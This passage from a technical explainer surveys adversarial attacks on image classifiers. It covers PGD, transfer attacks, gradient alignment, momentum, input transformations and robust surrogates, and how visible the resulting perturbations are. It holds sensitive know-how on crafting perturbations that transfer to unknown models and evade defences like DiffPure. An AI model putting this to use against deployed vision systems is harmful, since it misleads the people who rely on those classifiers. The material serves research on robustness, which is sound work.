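| ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 0.09 | 0.06/255 |
| Inception v3 | Any wrong label | 0.32 | 0.16/255 |
| Inception v3 | A random wrong label | 0.96 | 0.47/255 |
| Inception v3 | The least likely label | 2.22 | 1.1/255 |

All of these are far below the levels at which viewers noticed anything. The ResNet-50 figure is best read as a measure of how close the boundary is, since an evenly spread perturbation of 0.06/255 would disappear when the image was saved. Carlini and Wagner also write that they could obtain any desired label on ImageNet by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes it by one level. But random targets required about 1.5 levels on average in their results, so one level cannot have been enough for every image and label.

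### Attacks that use a fixed budget

The standard attack of the second type is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small gradient-sign step that raises the loss, clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original, and repeats. If the loss is locally linear, the sign step is the best choice for an L∞ budget, for the same reason as in the linear classifier.

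An attack on a known model succeeds much more often if it recomputes the gradient after each small step. Wang and colleagues attacked a known ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. One full-sized step fooled it on 49.2% of images, while ten steps of a tenth the size fooled it on 99.6%. The gradient at the original image is evidently a poor guide for a step as large as 16 levels.

PGD also doesn't depend on finding one rare weak spot. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. The perturbations pointed in very different directions, often close to 90° apart.

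Unlike DeepFool, PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its perturbation tends to fill the budget the attacker sets. A white-box PGD example at 16/255 can be as visible as a transfer example at 16/255, even if a change of one level would have worked. A success rate at a single budget can also hide differences between models. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained two versions of a small ResNet, with and without pooling layers (which merge neighbouring values), and PGD reduced both to 0% accuracy at 8/255. At 2/255, a stronger set of attacks left the version with pooling at 17.2% accuracy and the other at 1.1%. Median perturbation size, the usual score for minimum-distance attacks, avoids this problem.

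### Models trained to resist

Some defences make the boundary harder to find without moving it very far. Defensive distillation pushes a network's output probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. Its gradients become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner took gradients of the raw scores, before the network converts them to probabilities, and succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L2 distance their attack needed to reach a random target class only from 0.33 to 0.60.

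*Adversarial training* does move the boundary. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used, each training step first runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

One CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, and 64% against transfer attacks, so knowing the parameters still helped the attacker.

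Whether the larger perturbations become visible depends on the model and the norm. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median L2 distance of 0.80, about nine times the distance for the standard model. Spread evenly over the image, that changes each color value by only 0.53/255, which nobody is likely to see.

The L∞ results on CIFAR-10 get closer to what people can see. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a network on their own minimal perturbations and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Its accuracy was 90.8% on clean images, 47.5% at 6/255, 38.1% at 8/255 and 25.4% at 10/255. To fool this network on roughly three-quarters of images, the attacker therefore needed about 10/255, more than the 8/255 that over 80% of viewers detected in Redgrave and Czajka's bird photographs. (CIFAR-10 images are much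 smaller than those photographs, so the threshold may differ.)

The attacker had white-box access in all of these tests, including those where the attack needed a visible change. That access lets an attacker find the nearest point on the decision boundary, but the perturbation is tiny only if that point is close to the image. It usually is when the model hasn't been trained to resist attacks.

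## Why a perturbation must grow to fool an unknown model

In a transfer attack, the attacker never sees the target's gradient and uses a surrogate model's instead. The two gradients point in different directions, often very different ones, so the attacker has to perturb the input more to cross the target's decision boundary.

### The cost of a wrong direction

Near a given image, a small perturbation δ changes the target's loss by about δ · ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient. If the attacker takes a step of length r straight along the surrogate's gradient, the loss rises by about

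Δℓ ≈ r × ‖∇ℓ‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. In a white-box attack the two gradients are the same, so cos θ is 1. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), who derive this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, point out that cos θ is therefore the share of the white-box damage that a transfer attack of the same length achieves. It is called the *gradient alignment* of the two models.

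To raise the loss by a given amount, the attacker needs a step of length Δℓ / (‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ), which grows as 1/cos θ. In the previous section's two-pixel classifier, with weights of 3 and 4, the boundary was a distance of 2 from the input. If the attacker's surrogate uses only the first pixel, the cosine between the two models' weights is 3/5, so the attacker must move 2/0.6 ≈ 3.33 to reach the boundary. This matches the distance found earlier for changing only the first pixel.

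For the 224 × 224 photograph, an L2 distance of 0.5 is an average (root-mean-square) change of about 0.33/255 per value. If the target's boundary is that far away and cos θ is 0.05, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.5/0.05 = 10, or about 6.6/255 per value, which is within the 4/255 to 8/255 range where attentive viewers start to notice. These numbers are illustrative, and the distance and cosine vary a lot between models and images.

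An L∞ budget must grow by a similar factor. Suppose every pixel value matters equally to the target, and the two models agree on which way to move 52.5% of them. The other 47.5% move the wrong way, leaving a net 5% of the white-box effect, so the attacker again needs 20 times the white-box budget.

The formula assumes that the target's gradient stays constant along the whole step. Demontis and colleagues note that this is reasonable for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the model is linear or only slightly curved. Deep networks can curve a lot within a few pixel levels. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) measured the gradient of a ResNet-50 on clean images and on images that PGD had perturbed by up to 4/255. Its average norm rose from 0.056 to 0.453. An estimate based on the clean image can therefore be too high if the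 loss steepens along the way, or too low if the gradient turns. In one example from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), ResNet-152's label for a photograph switched between wrong and right several times as the image moved steadily along VGG-16's gradient. The 1/cos θ rule is best treated as an order-of-magnitude guide.

### How well real gradients line up

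Liu and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04. If the rule is taken literally, the perturbation must be 25 to 100 times as long as the white-box one. Ma and colleagues found similar values in later models, with 0.043 between a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18, and 0.026 between two sizes of vision transformer. The two ResNets gave the same label to 80.7% of images, so models can agree on most images while their gradients are almost perpendicular.

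Even a cosine of 0.02 is well above chance, because two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. This is why a perturbation computed on a surrogate fools other models more often than random noise of the same size.

Liu and colleagues tested perturbations of very different sizes. The table gives their average size as the root-mean-square change in pixel values, on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy is the share of images a network still classified correctly, so lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

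| Perturbation | Average change | Accuracy of the surrogates | Accuracy of other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one surrogate | 1.2–1.6 | 0% | 84–100% |
| Large, one surrogate | 22.5–23.8 | 0% | 5–39% |
| Large, four surrogates | 17.2–17.8 | 0% | 0–6% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | – | 67–86% |

The small perturbations fooled the surrogate on every image but usually failed on the other networks. The large ones usually transferred, but they changed values by 23 levels on average, and a budget of 16/255 allows no value to change by more than 16. Liu and colleagues produced them by making the attack take larger steps, without looking for the smallest perturbation that would transfer. The two sizes are far apart, and the results don't show where between them perturbations start to transfer in most cases.

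Researchers searched along a single gradient direction for the smallest change that would transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-152. Fooling ResNet-152 on every image required average changes of up to 80.9 levels, which would be clearly visible.

### The choice of target and surrogate

The formula also contains the norm of the target's gradient, which the attacker cannot control. Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, each in a strongly and a weakly regularized version. Regularization penalizes complicated solutions during training, which tends to make the model smoother. Within each kind, the smoother target had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Gradient size can't be compared this way across kinds, since a linear model with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to attack.

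Gradient alignment predicted transfer between the digit classifiers. The higher the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients, the closer the transfer attack's error rate came to that of a white-box attack. The results were similar for classifiers of Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app.

Some target models are easy to fool for reasons that a gradient doesn't capture. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no usable gradient, yet small perturbations made on other models often fooled them on the digit images. One tree labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a 0 to 1 scale, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much harder to fool on the malware task, where the attacker could change only a few features and was unlikely to affect every tree.

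Smoother models were harder to fool but made better surrogates. Their gradients were more stable and, on average, aligned better with those of other models. This held even when the attacker had only a fifth as much training data. But fooling a smooth surrogate took a larger perturbation, so choosing a surrogate whose attacks transfer well can also make the perturbation easier to see.

Transfer between two models also depends on which one is the surrogate. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked ImageNet networks with a budget of 15/255. Perturbations computed on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while those computed on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 15.9% of the time. The cosine between the two models' gradients at a given image is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so it cannot explain this difference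 on its own. The two targets may differ in gradient norm or in distance to the boundary, and one surrogate may produce noisier gradients.

### How an attack overfits its surrogate

The cosines so far compare gradients at the unaltered image. An iterative attack recomputes the surrogate's gradient after every step, and following these new gradients can move the perturbation further from one that works on the target.

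Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, compared the gradients of the surrogate and target over many attack iterations for ten pairs of networks. After the first few steps, the gradients became less and less alike. Each gradient depends partly on how wrong the network's current prediction is and partly on which of its internal units are active. Because the attack optimizes the perturbation on the surrogate, the surrogate's prediction is usually more wrong than the target's even after one step. This makes the surrogate's next gradient differ more from the target's, and the gap can keep growing.

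To test this explanation, Li and colleagues replaced parts of the surrogate's gradient with the target's own values, which a real transfer attacker could not do. Replacing either the part that depends on the prediction or the pattern of active units improved transfer considerably. The prediction mattered more at first, and the active units slightly more by the end. All the networks were VGG-19s, so gradients can diverge even between models with the same architecture.

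Researchers call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that memorizes its training examples and does poorly on new ones. Ma and colleagues illustrate it with an image whose perturbation failed to transfer. The perturbed image sat on a sharp peak of the surrogate's loss, but the target's loss had no such peak there. Liu and colleagues found a small region close to an image where VGG-16 gave wrong labels and the other four networks gave correct ones. An attack that used VGG-16 as its surrogate and ended in that region would not transfer to the other four.

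Part of the problem is noise in the surrogate's gradient. Wu and colleagues averaged the gradient over many copies of an image with random noise added, and the average aligned better with the target's gradient than the surrogate's original gradient did. The cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the target's gradient rose as they used more copies.

Although iterative attacks can overfit the surrogate, extra steps seem to help when it is a good stand-in for the target and can hurt when it isn't. In Wu and colleagues' tests with VGG-13 as the surrogate, going from one step to five raised the success rate against the closely related VGG-16 from 58.8% to 90.7%, but lowered it against ResNet-18, which has a different design, from 35.5% to 26.8%.

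### Why the smallest perturbation rarely transfers

A minimum-distance attack stops as soon as the surrogate changes its label. DeepFool, for example, ends up about 2% past the surrogate's boundary. Even if the target's gradient had the same direction as the surrogate's, the example would fail if the target's boundary were 5% further away. If the boundaries were equally far away but the cosine between the two gradients were 0.05, the perturbation would cover only about a twentieth of the distance to the target's boundary.

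An attacker can build in a safety margin by continuing past the surrogate's boundary. Carlini and Wagner included a setting for this, κ (kappa), in the second term of their attack:

g = max(highest score of any other label − score of the wanted label, −κ)

With κ = 0, the attack can stop once the wanted label has the highest score, but with κ = 20, it continues until that label leads by 20. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that Carlini and Wagner found their examples transferred more often as κ increased. Their examples also transferred to networks trained with defensive distillation.

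A rough calculation shows how large the margin κ might have to be. Suppose the correct label leads by 2 points on the surrogate, and a perturbation of length 0.5 removes that lead. If the target's boundary is equally far away, but the perturbation has a cosine of 0.05 with the target's gradient, it needs a length of 0.5/0.05 = 10 to cross that boundary. If the surrogate's scores kept changing at the same rate, a perturbation of that length would shift the gap between the labels by 40 points and leave the wrong label 38 points ahead, so the attacker would need κ = 38. Real networks are nonlinear, so this is not a prediction for any particular model. But raising κ mostly makes the perturbation longer and does little to turn it towards the target's gradient.

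Demontis and colleagues use attacks that make the surrogate as confident as possible in its wrong prediction within a fixed budget, because such examples are more likely to transfer than minimum-distance ones. PGD does much the same when it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. A white-box attack doesn't need the extra perturbation, but in a transfer attack it may move the example across the target's decision boundary.

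### Why a chosen label is harder

A targeted attack needs a larger perturbation than an untargeted one, even with full access to the model. In Carlini and Wagner's white-box tests on Inception v3, forcing a randomly chosen wrong label took three times the L2 distance needed to cause any wrong label. If the cosine were 0.05 for both attacks, the average change per value would rise to about 9.4/255 for the targeted attack and 3.2/255 for the untargeted one.

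The measured difference is much larger than a factor of three. Liu and colleagues made targeted examples with an average change of about 23 levels. The surrogate gave the target label every time, but the other networks gave it only 0% to 4% of the time. Raising the average change to about 31 levels still left those rates at 5% or less, so a larger perturbation in the same direction is not enough.

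One reason is that most labels don't appear anywhere near the attacker's path. Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it, and mapped the labels each network gave. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole map. Far from the original image, the networks also disagreed about which labels applied. An untargeted attack can succeed in any of those regions where the label is wrong.

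When two of the networks misclassified the same untargeted example made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, far above chance. Some of this agreement arises because the networks assign a few labels to many perturbed images. "Jigsaw puzzle" alone made up 7% to 15% of each network's wrong labels. The agreement therefore gives little help to an attacker who wants a specific label, unless it is one of those few.

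### What several surrogates buy

Attackers can improve the direction by computing the perturbation on several surrogates at once. Suppose there are k surrogates with gradients of equal norm, and every pair of models, including each surrogate and the target, has a cosine of ρ. The average of the surrogates' gradients keeps the same component along the target's gradient, but the differences between the surrogates partly cancel, so the average is shorter. If each gradient has length 1:

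- The average has a component of ρ along the target's gradient.
- Its length is √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

Dividing the first by the second gives the new alignment:

cos θ = ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The next table applies this to the photograph, with a white-box distance of 0.5 and ρ = 0.05.

| Surrogates | Alignment with the target | Length needed | Average change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 6.6/255 |
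| 4 | 0.09 | 5.4 | 3.5/255 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 3.8 | 2.5/255 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 1.6/255 |
| No limit | 0.22 | 2.2 | 1.5/255 |

Ten surrogates cut the required perturbation length by more than half, but the next ninety help much less. The alignment cannot exceed √ρ, so even with unlimited surrogates the attacker needs a perturbation about 4.5 times as long as the white-box one.

The calculation is optimistic if the surrogates resemble one another more than they resemble the target. If their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with one another but only 0.05 with the target's, the alignment levels off at 0.05/√0.2, or about 0.11, and the length never falls below about 4.5. Ma and colleagues saw a similar limit when they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to imitate other networks before attacking it. Imitating one ResNet-18 improved transfer considerably, but imitating four added little more.

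Liu and colleagues' results with four surrogates are consistent with the formula. The average change was about 17 levels, compared with about 23 for a single surrogate, though still above 16/255. The attack was also more effective, with the network left out of it classifying at most 6% of the images correctly. Using four surrogates helped targeted attacks even more. At an average change of about 30 levels, the network left out gave the target label on 11% to 46% of images, depending on the network.

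Liu and colleagues also submitted examples to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. Among the targeted examples, 57% of those made on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made on four networks produced labels irrelevant to the original image. Labels close to the target were rarer, at 2% and 18% respectively. The researchers judged the labels themselves because Clarifai's set of labels differed from ImageNet's.

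An averaged gradient works less well against each surrogate than that surrogate's own gradient. When Liu and colleagues took a single gradient step on four surrogates, the surrogates still classified 1% to 17% of the images correctly. They suggest that the combined gradient is almost perpendicular to each surrogate's own. That seems too strong if the gradients are of similar size, because the average of four perpendicular gradients of equal length has a cosine of 0.5 with each. Even then, the combined step would have to be about twice as long to do the same damage to each surrogate.

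### Shared features and small perturbations that transfer

One objection to this account is that models trained on similar data learn similar things, so a small perturbation should often work on all of them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the best-known version of this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a *feature* as any function that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if that number is correlated with the correct label. A useful feature is *non-robust* if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. Two models are therefore likely to learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that changes those features will affect both.

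Their main experiment tests whether such features really predict labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation so that an ordinary network classifies the image as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the image "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these seemingly mislabelled images, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

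The new network reached good accuracy on the ordinary images. The visible content of its training images didn't match their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real cats. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples work this way, and they cite another researcher's construction that doesn't use such patterns.

Shared features are a good explanation for why transfer happens at all. They would account for gradient cosines well above chance, and they may explain why some small perturbations transferred in Liu and colleagues' tests. In those tests, examples made on VGG-16 with an average change of 1.55 levels fooled GoogLeNet on 16% of images. Some of those images may have been close to GoogLeNet's boundary.

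But models can share some features and still have very different gradients. The multi-surrogate formula treats each model's gradient as the sum of a part common to all the models and a part unique to that model. When the cosine between two models' gradients is 0.05, the shared part makes up only 5% of each gradient's squared length. An attacker with one surrogate cannot tell the two parts apart, so most of the perturbation follows the surrogate's unique part, which has no effect on the target. Even an attacker who could isolate the shared part perfectly, which is equivalent to having unlimited surrogates, would still need a perturbation about 4.5 times the white-box length.

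The shared part may also be easier to see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as more robust ones, and uses this connection to make targeted examples that transfer. Ma and colleagues found that perturbations from their fine-tuned surrogate, which transferred better, differed from the original surrogate's mainly in their coarse, low-frequency part. They link that part to features that people also recognize. If that is right, the patterns that transfer best tend to be coarser, and so easier to see at the same norm.

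## How techniques that improve transfer make perturbations easier to see

A budget of 16/255 limits only the largest change to any pixel value, so two perturbations with that budget can differ greatly in *energy*, the sum of the squared changes. Researchers usually report energy as the root-mean-square change per value. If 19% of the values change by the full 16 levels and the rest stay the same, the root-mean-square change is 7 levels. It rises to 12 if 56% change by 16 levels, and to 16 if all of them do.

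Perturbations with equal energy can differ in visibility. Coarse blotches are easier to see than fine noise, and an image's texture can mask a pattern that follows the image.

Most techniques that improve transfer increase the perturbation's energy, make its pattern coarser, or make the pattern follow the image's content less closely, though some seem to do very little of this.

### Momentum and saturation

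The plain iterative attack, I-FGSM, moves each pixel value up or down at every step according to the sign of the current gradient. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ gₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here J is the surrogate's loss, α is the step size and μ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. Dividing by the L1 norm gives every gradient the same size, so that no single step dominates. Transfer was best at μ of about 1, where the attack adds up all the gradients so far. The step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, so a pixel value changes by the full budget only if every step moves it in the same direction.

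The next table follows one pixel value through five steps of 3.2 levels. For simplicity, both attacks get the same made-up gradients.

| Step | Gradient | Change so far, plain attack | Running total | Change so far, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3.2 | 3 | +3.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +6.4 |
| 3 | −1 | −3.2 | 1 | +9.6 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | 3 | +12.8 |
| 5 | −1 | −3.2 | 2 | +16 |

The plain attack goes back and forth and ends 3.2 levels below the start. The momentum attack ends at the limit because its running total never changes sign. A perturbation is *saturated* when many of its pixels end at the limit.

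Momentum helps transfer partly because it accumulates gradients over several steps, so a gradient that briefly points into a region where only the surrogate is wrong has little effect on the total. Dong and colleagues found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. The examples they made by attacking Inception v3 at a budget of 16/255 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% without. Their second explanation is that steadier updates give the perturbation a larger L2 norm, which may itself help transfer.

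Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, tested the second explanation. At a budget of 16/255, PGD's root-mean-square change was around 7 levels, because the gradient is large at a few pixels and small at most of them. The momentum attacks reached around 12, and the one-step FGSM pushed every pixel to the limit. The researchers then ran three experiments with seven optimization methods, four surrogates and nine targets:

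- They stopped every attack at the same loss on the surrogate. Methods that ended with a larger root-mean-square change generally transferred better.
- They rewarded the attacks for moving further from the original image, again stopping at the same loss. Transfer improved in every case.
- They stopped the attacks at a root-mean-square change of 15 levels. Nearly all the methods then transferred about equally well.

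In the first experiment, the momentum methods were among those with the smallest perturbations and the worst transfer, and they transferred less well than plain gradient descent. Momentum's usual advantage may therefore depend on continuing to change pixels after the surrogate is fooled.

The third experiment is less conclusive than it appears. A root-mean-square change of 15 under a limit of 16 means that nearly all the values changed by close to the limit, so the perturbations could differ in little except the signs of those changes. All seven methods also followed a gradient, and none transformed the image or altered the surrogate.

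FGSM's perturbations have more energy than the momentum attack's but transfer less well, so a perturbation's direction clearly matters as well as its energy. In Dong and colleagues' test on Inception v4, FGSM's success rate was 28.2%, compared with 48.8% for the momentum attack.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of transfer in real computer-vision settings, also found that transfer was closely related to the L2 norm and not to the L∞ norm. Raising the L2 norm while holding the L∞ norm at 0.1 could increase transfer. The study notes a common belief that human vision is insensitive to L2 norms, whereas Chen and colleagues treat a larger L2 norm as more visible. At least for the same pattern on the same image, a larger L2 norm means more contrast, which makes the perturbation easier to see.

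Dong and colleagues argue that momentum makes attacks less visible because it reaches a required success rate at a smaller budget. This is true only if the budget falls far enough. By Chen and colleagues' figures, and assuming that energy scales with the budget, a momentum attack would have to lower its budget to about 9/255 to match the root-mean-square change of PGD at 16/255. Dong and colleagues' L2 budget doesn't show how large a perturbation was either. They gave each of ten steps a tenth of the budget, so a perturbation used all of it only if every step pointed the same way. Ten perpendicular steps would have used 32% of it.

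### How much transfer has improved at one budget

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, every attack had a budget of 16/255. The iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255, and most used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates for some of the attacks on 1,000 images.

| Attack | Main change to the computation | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
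| FGSM | One full-sized step | 49.2% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | Ten small steps | 99.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| GRA | Averages gradients from nearby images | 97.5% | 81.9% | 46.3% |
| MEF | Looks for a flat region of high loss | 99.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| DIM | Resizes and pads the image | 98.7% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| OPS | Combines transformations with random perturbations | 99.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |
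| BFA | Suppresses features specific to the surrogate | 98.4% | 84.8% | 52.7% |
| DRA | Retrains the surrogate | 94.3% | 95.0% | 75.3% |
| LTP | Trains a network to make perturbations | 99.6% | 98.8% | 53.5% |

The gradient relevance attack (GRA) gives up a little success on the surrogate for much better transfer. At each step, it samples points around the current image and uses their average gradient to correct the image's own gradient. It also penalizes pixels whose gradient changes sign from one step to the next. GRA fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, slightly less often than I-FGSM did, but its success rate was more than four times as high on Inception-v3 and six times as high on the vision transformer. MEF and OPS did even better.

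These gains came without any increase in the L∞ budget, so they are good evidence that a better direction can substitute for a larger budget. The benchmark measures only success rate, not how the images look. Wang and colleagues also built the input-transformation, feature and surrogate attacks on MI-FGSM by default, so the perturbations from those attacks are likely to contain some of the saturation that momentum causes.

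### Transforming the image

An input-transformation attack alters the image before computing the gradient, so it follows ∇J(T(x)), where T might resize, shift or rotate the image. A perturbation that depends on the exact positions of particular pixels in the surrogate's input tends to stop working when the image is transformed. The attack therefore favours patterns that still work, and these are more likely to work on another model.

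The diverse inputs method (DI, or DIM in the table) randomly resizes and pads the image. Zhao and colleagues tested it without momentum and gave every transformation attack the same number of altered copies. DI raised PGD's success rate from 79.6% to 99.0% on DenseNet-121 and from 43.6% to 69.8% on Inception-v3, and it beat later transformation attacks. They attribute this to its greater diversity, since its transformations changed the surrogate's top score far more than the others did. Its image-quality scores were nearly the same as PGD's, apart from FID, which makes it the clearest exception to the idea that perturbations must be more visible to transfer better.

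Shifting the image can have a larger effect on the pattern. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted a perturbation that would work on many slightly shifted copies of an image. With shifts of up to 7 pixels in each direction, that would take 15 × 15 = 225 gradients per step. They found a shortcut:

1. Assume that the network responds to a slightly shifted image almost as it does to the original. The gradients of the shifted copies are then all nearly the same.
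2. Shift each of these gradients back by the amount its image was shifted.
3. Average them, giving less weight to larger shifts.

The result is the original gradient blurred with a 15 × 15 kernel, so the attacker computes only one gradient. The sign step turns the blurred gradient into patches of neighbouring pixels that change in the same direction. If the gradient were pure pixel-to-pixel noise, the patches would average about 15 pixels across. On the desktop monitor described earlier, that is about 1.3 light-dark cycles per degree, compared with as many as 20 for unblurred noise. Real gradients have more structure, but the published examples do get smoother as the kernel grows.

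Blurring the gradient in FGSM leaves the energy of the perturbation almost unchanged, because nearly every pixel value still moves by the full 16 levels. Any gain in transfer must therefore come from the perturbation's pattern. For adversarial examples made on Inception v3, the blur raised FGSM's success rate from 2.1% to 18.4% against HGD, a defence that removes noise before classification. Against an Inception-ResNet trained on adversarial examples from several models, the rate rose from 7.0% to 22.3%.

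The gain depends heavily on the target. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, adding the blur to momentum raised the success rate on Inception-v3 only from 37.4% to 38.9%, and lowered it on Swin, another transformer, from 28.1% to 19.0%. Against the DiffPure defence, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, the rate rose from 13.3% to 32.3%. An attacker who expects a defence therefore has the most reason to use a coarse perturbation.

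### Low-frequency perturbations

An attack's success against a defence can depend closely on the spatial frequency of its perturbations. Zhao and colleagues showed this by testing two defences, NRP and DiffPure, against two attacks, CDA and PI. NRP is a network trained to remove coarse, object-like perturbations, while DiffPure works with fine random noise. CDA produces coarse perturbations, and PI, a momentum attack, produces finer ones.

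| Attack | Success against NRP | Success against DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| CDA (coarse) | 3.9% | 62.0% |
| PI (fine) | 93.3% | 20.4% |

Each defence mostly removed the kind of perturbation it was designed to target. The reversal is hard to explain by overall attack strength, but frequency may not explain all of it, because the two attacks also differ in other ways.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) ran a more controlled test in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They restricted attacks to chosen frequency bands and tested them against leading defences from a 2017 competition. The restriction improved the attacks only when it kept the low frequencies. Defences based on adversarial training were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models were. At the competition's perturbation limit of 16/255, they found these perturbations perceptible.

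That agrees with what is known about the eye, though coarse changes aren't always conspicuous. Viewers may mistake a very gradual change for uneven lighting or a colour cast, particularly if they have never seen the original. A sign step tends to produce blotches with sharp edges, which have no such natural explanation in most photographs.

### Disrupting intermediate features

A classifier computes many layers of features before it outputs a label. Feature attacks replace the usual loss with the distance between the altered image's features and the original's at a chosen layer. Early layers respond to colours and simple textures, and the last layers are specific to the model. Zhao and colleagues found that a middle layer always worked best, probably because its features are meaningful enough to affect the label and general enough for other models to share.

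Early feature-level attacks disturbed all the features at the chosen layer. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) averages gradients over many randomly masked copies of the image to find the features the classifier consistently relies on, then concentrates on those. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FIA fooled a vision transformer 61.8% of the time, compared with 21.2% for PGD.

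Wang and colleagues reported a success rate of only 12.6% for the same attack on a vision transformer, also with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. They ran the attack for ten steps, while Zhao and colleagues ran it for 50, and other settings may have differed too. The gap is so large that success rates from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

Feature attacks vary in how they affect an image's appearance. TAP, an early one, includes a term that rewards smooth perturbations. Zhao and colleagues found that feature attacks almost always had worse image-quality scores than PGD. They also found that the wrong labels clustered on a few classes, often ones with rich textures, such as "brain coral" and "jigsaw puzzle". These attacks may be overlaying the image with a texture that many models recognise, though the labels alone don't prove it.

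### Changing the surrogate

An attacker can also keep the attack as it is and get better gradients from the surrogate. Some methods do this by changing only how the gradient is calculated. ResNets contain skip connections, which carry information past a group of layers, and the skip gradient method sends more of the gradient through them. Linear backpropagation calculates the gradient as if no internal units were switched off. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it raised the success rate on DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 98.1%, with no measurable change in the surrogate's accuracy.

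Other methods retrain or restructure the surrogate to make it smoother. A surrogate can produce transferable attacks even if it classifies poorly. One method, IAA, reached a 99.5% attack success rate on DenseNet-121 while the surrogate's accuracy fell to 34.9%.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, adversarially trained surrogate networks against only very small perturbations. Examples made on these slightly robust surrogates transferred much better in targeted attacks, even from convolutional networks to transformers. Springer et al. argue that an ordinary network relies partly on fragile features specific to it, while a strongly robust one ignores many features that ordinary targets depend on. A slightly robust network is in between, so its gradient points more towards features that the target also uses.

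Zhao and colleagues' results for two robust surrogates fit this account. One surrogate kept 96.4% accuracy on clean images, and its examples fooled DenseNet-121 99.1% of the time. Examples from the other surrogate, which appears to be more robust, fooled DenseNet-121 77.7% of the time, slightly less than PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50. But they did much better on targets that were hard for PGD. They fooled the vision transformer 73.3% of the time and an adversarially trained model 62.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% and 22.1% for PGD.

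Robust surrogates also change how the perturbation looks. The gradients of ordinary networks look like noise to a person, while those of robust networks tend to follow the outlines and parts of objects. The more robust surrogate produced smooth perturbations that left the structure of the image largely intact. The resulting images scored better than PGD's on SSIM but worse on the other image-quality measures. A viewer might therefore see a change in shading on the object instead of grain across the picture. The shading could be easier to overlook in a single image but still be obvious beside the original.

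### Trained generators

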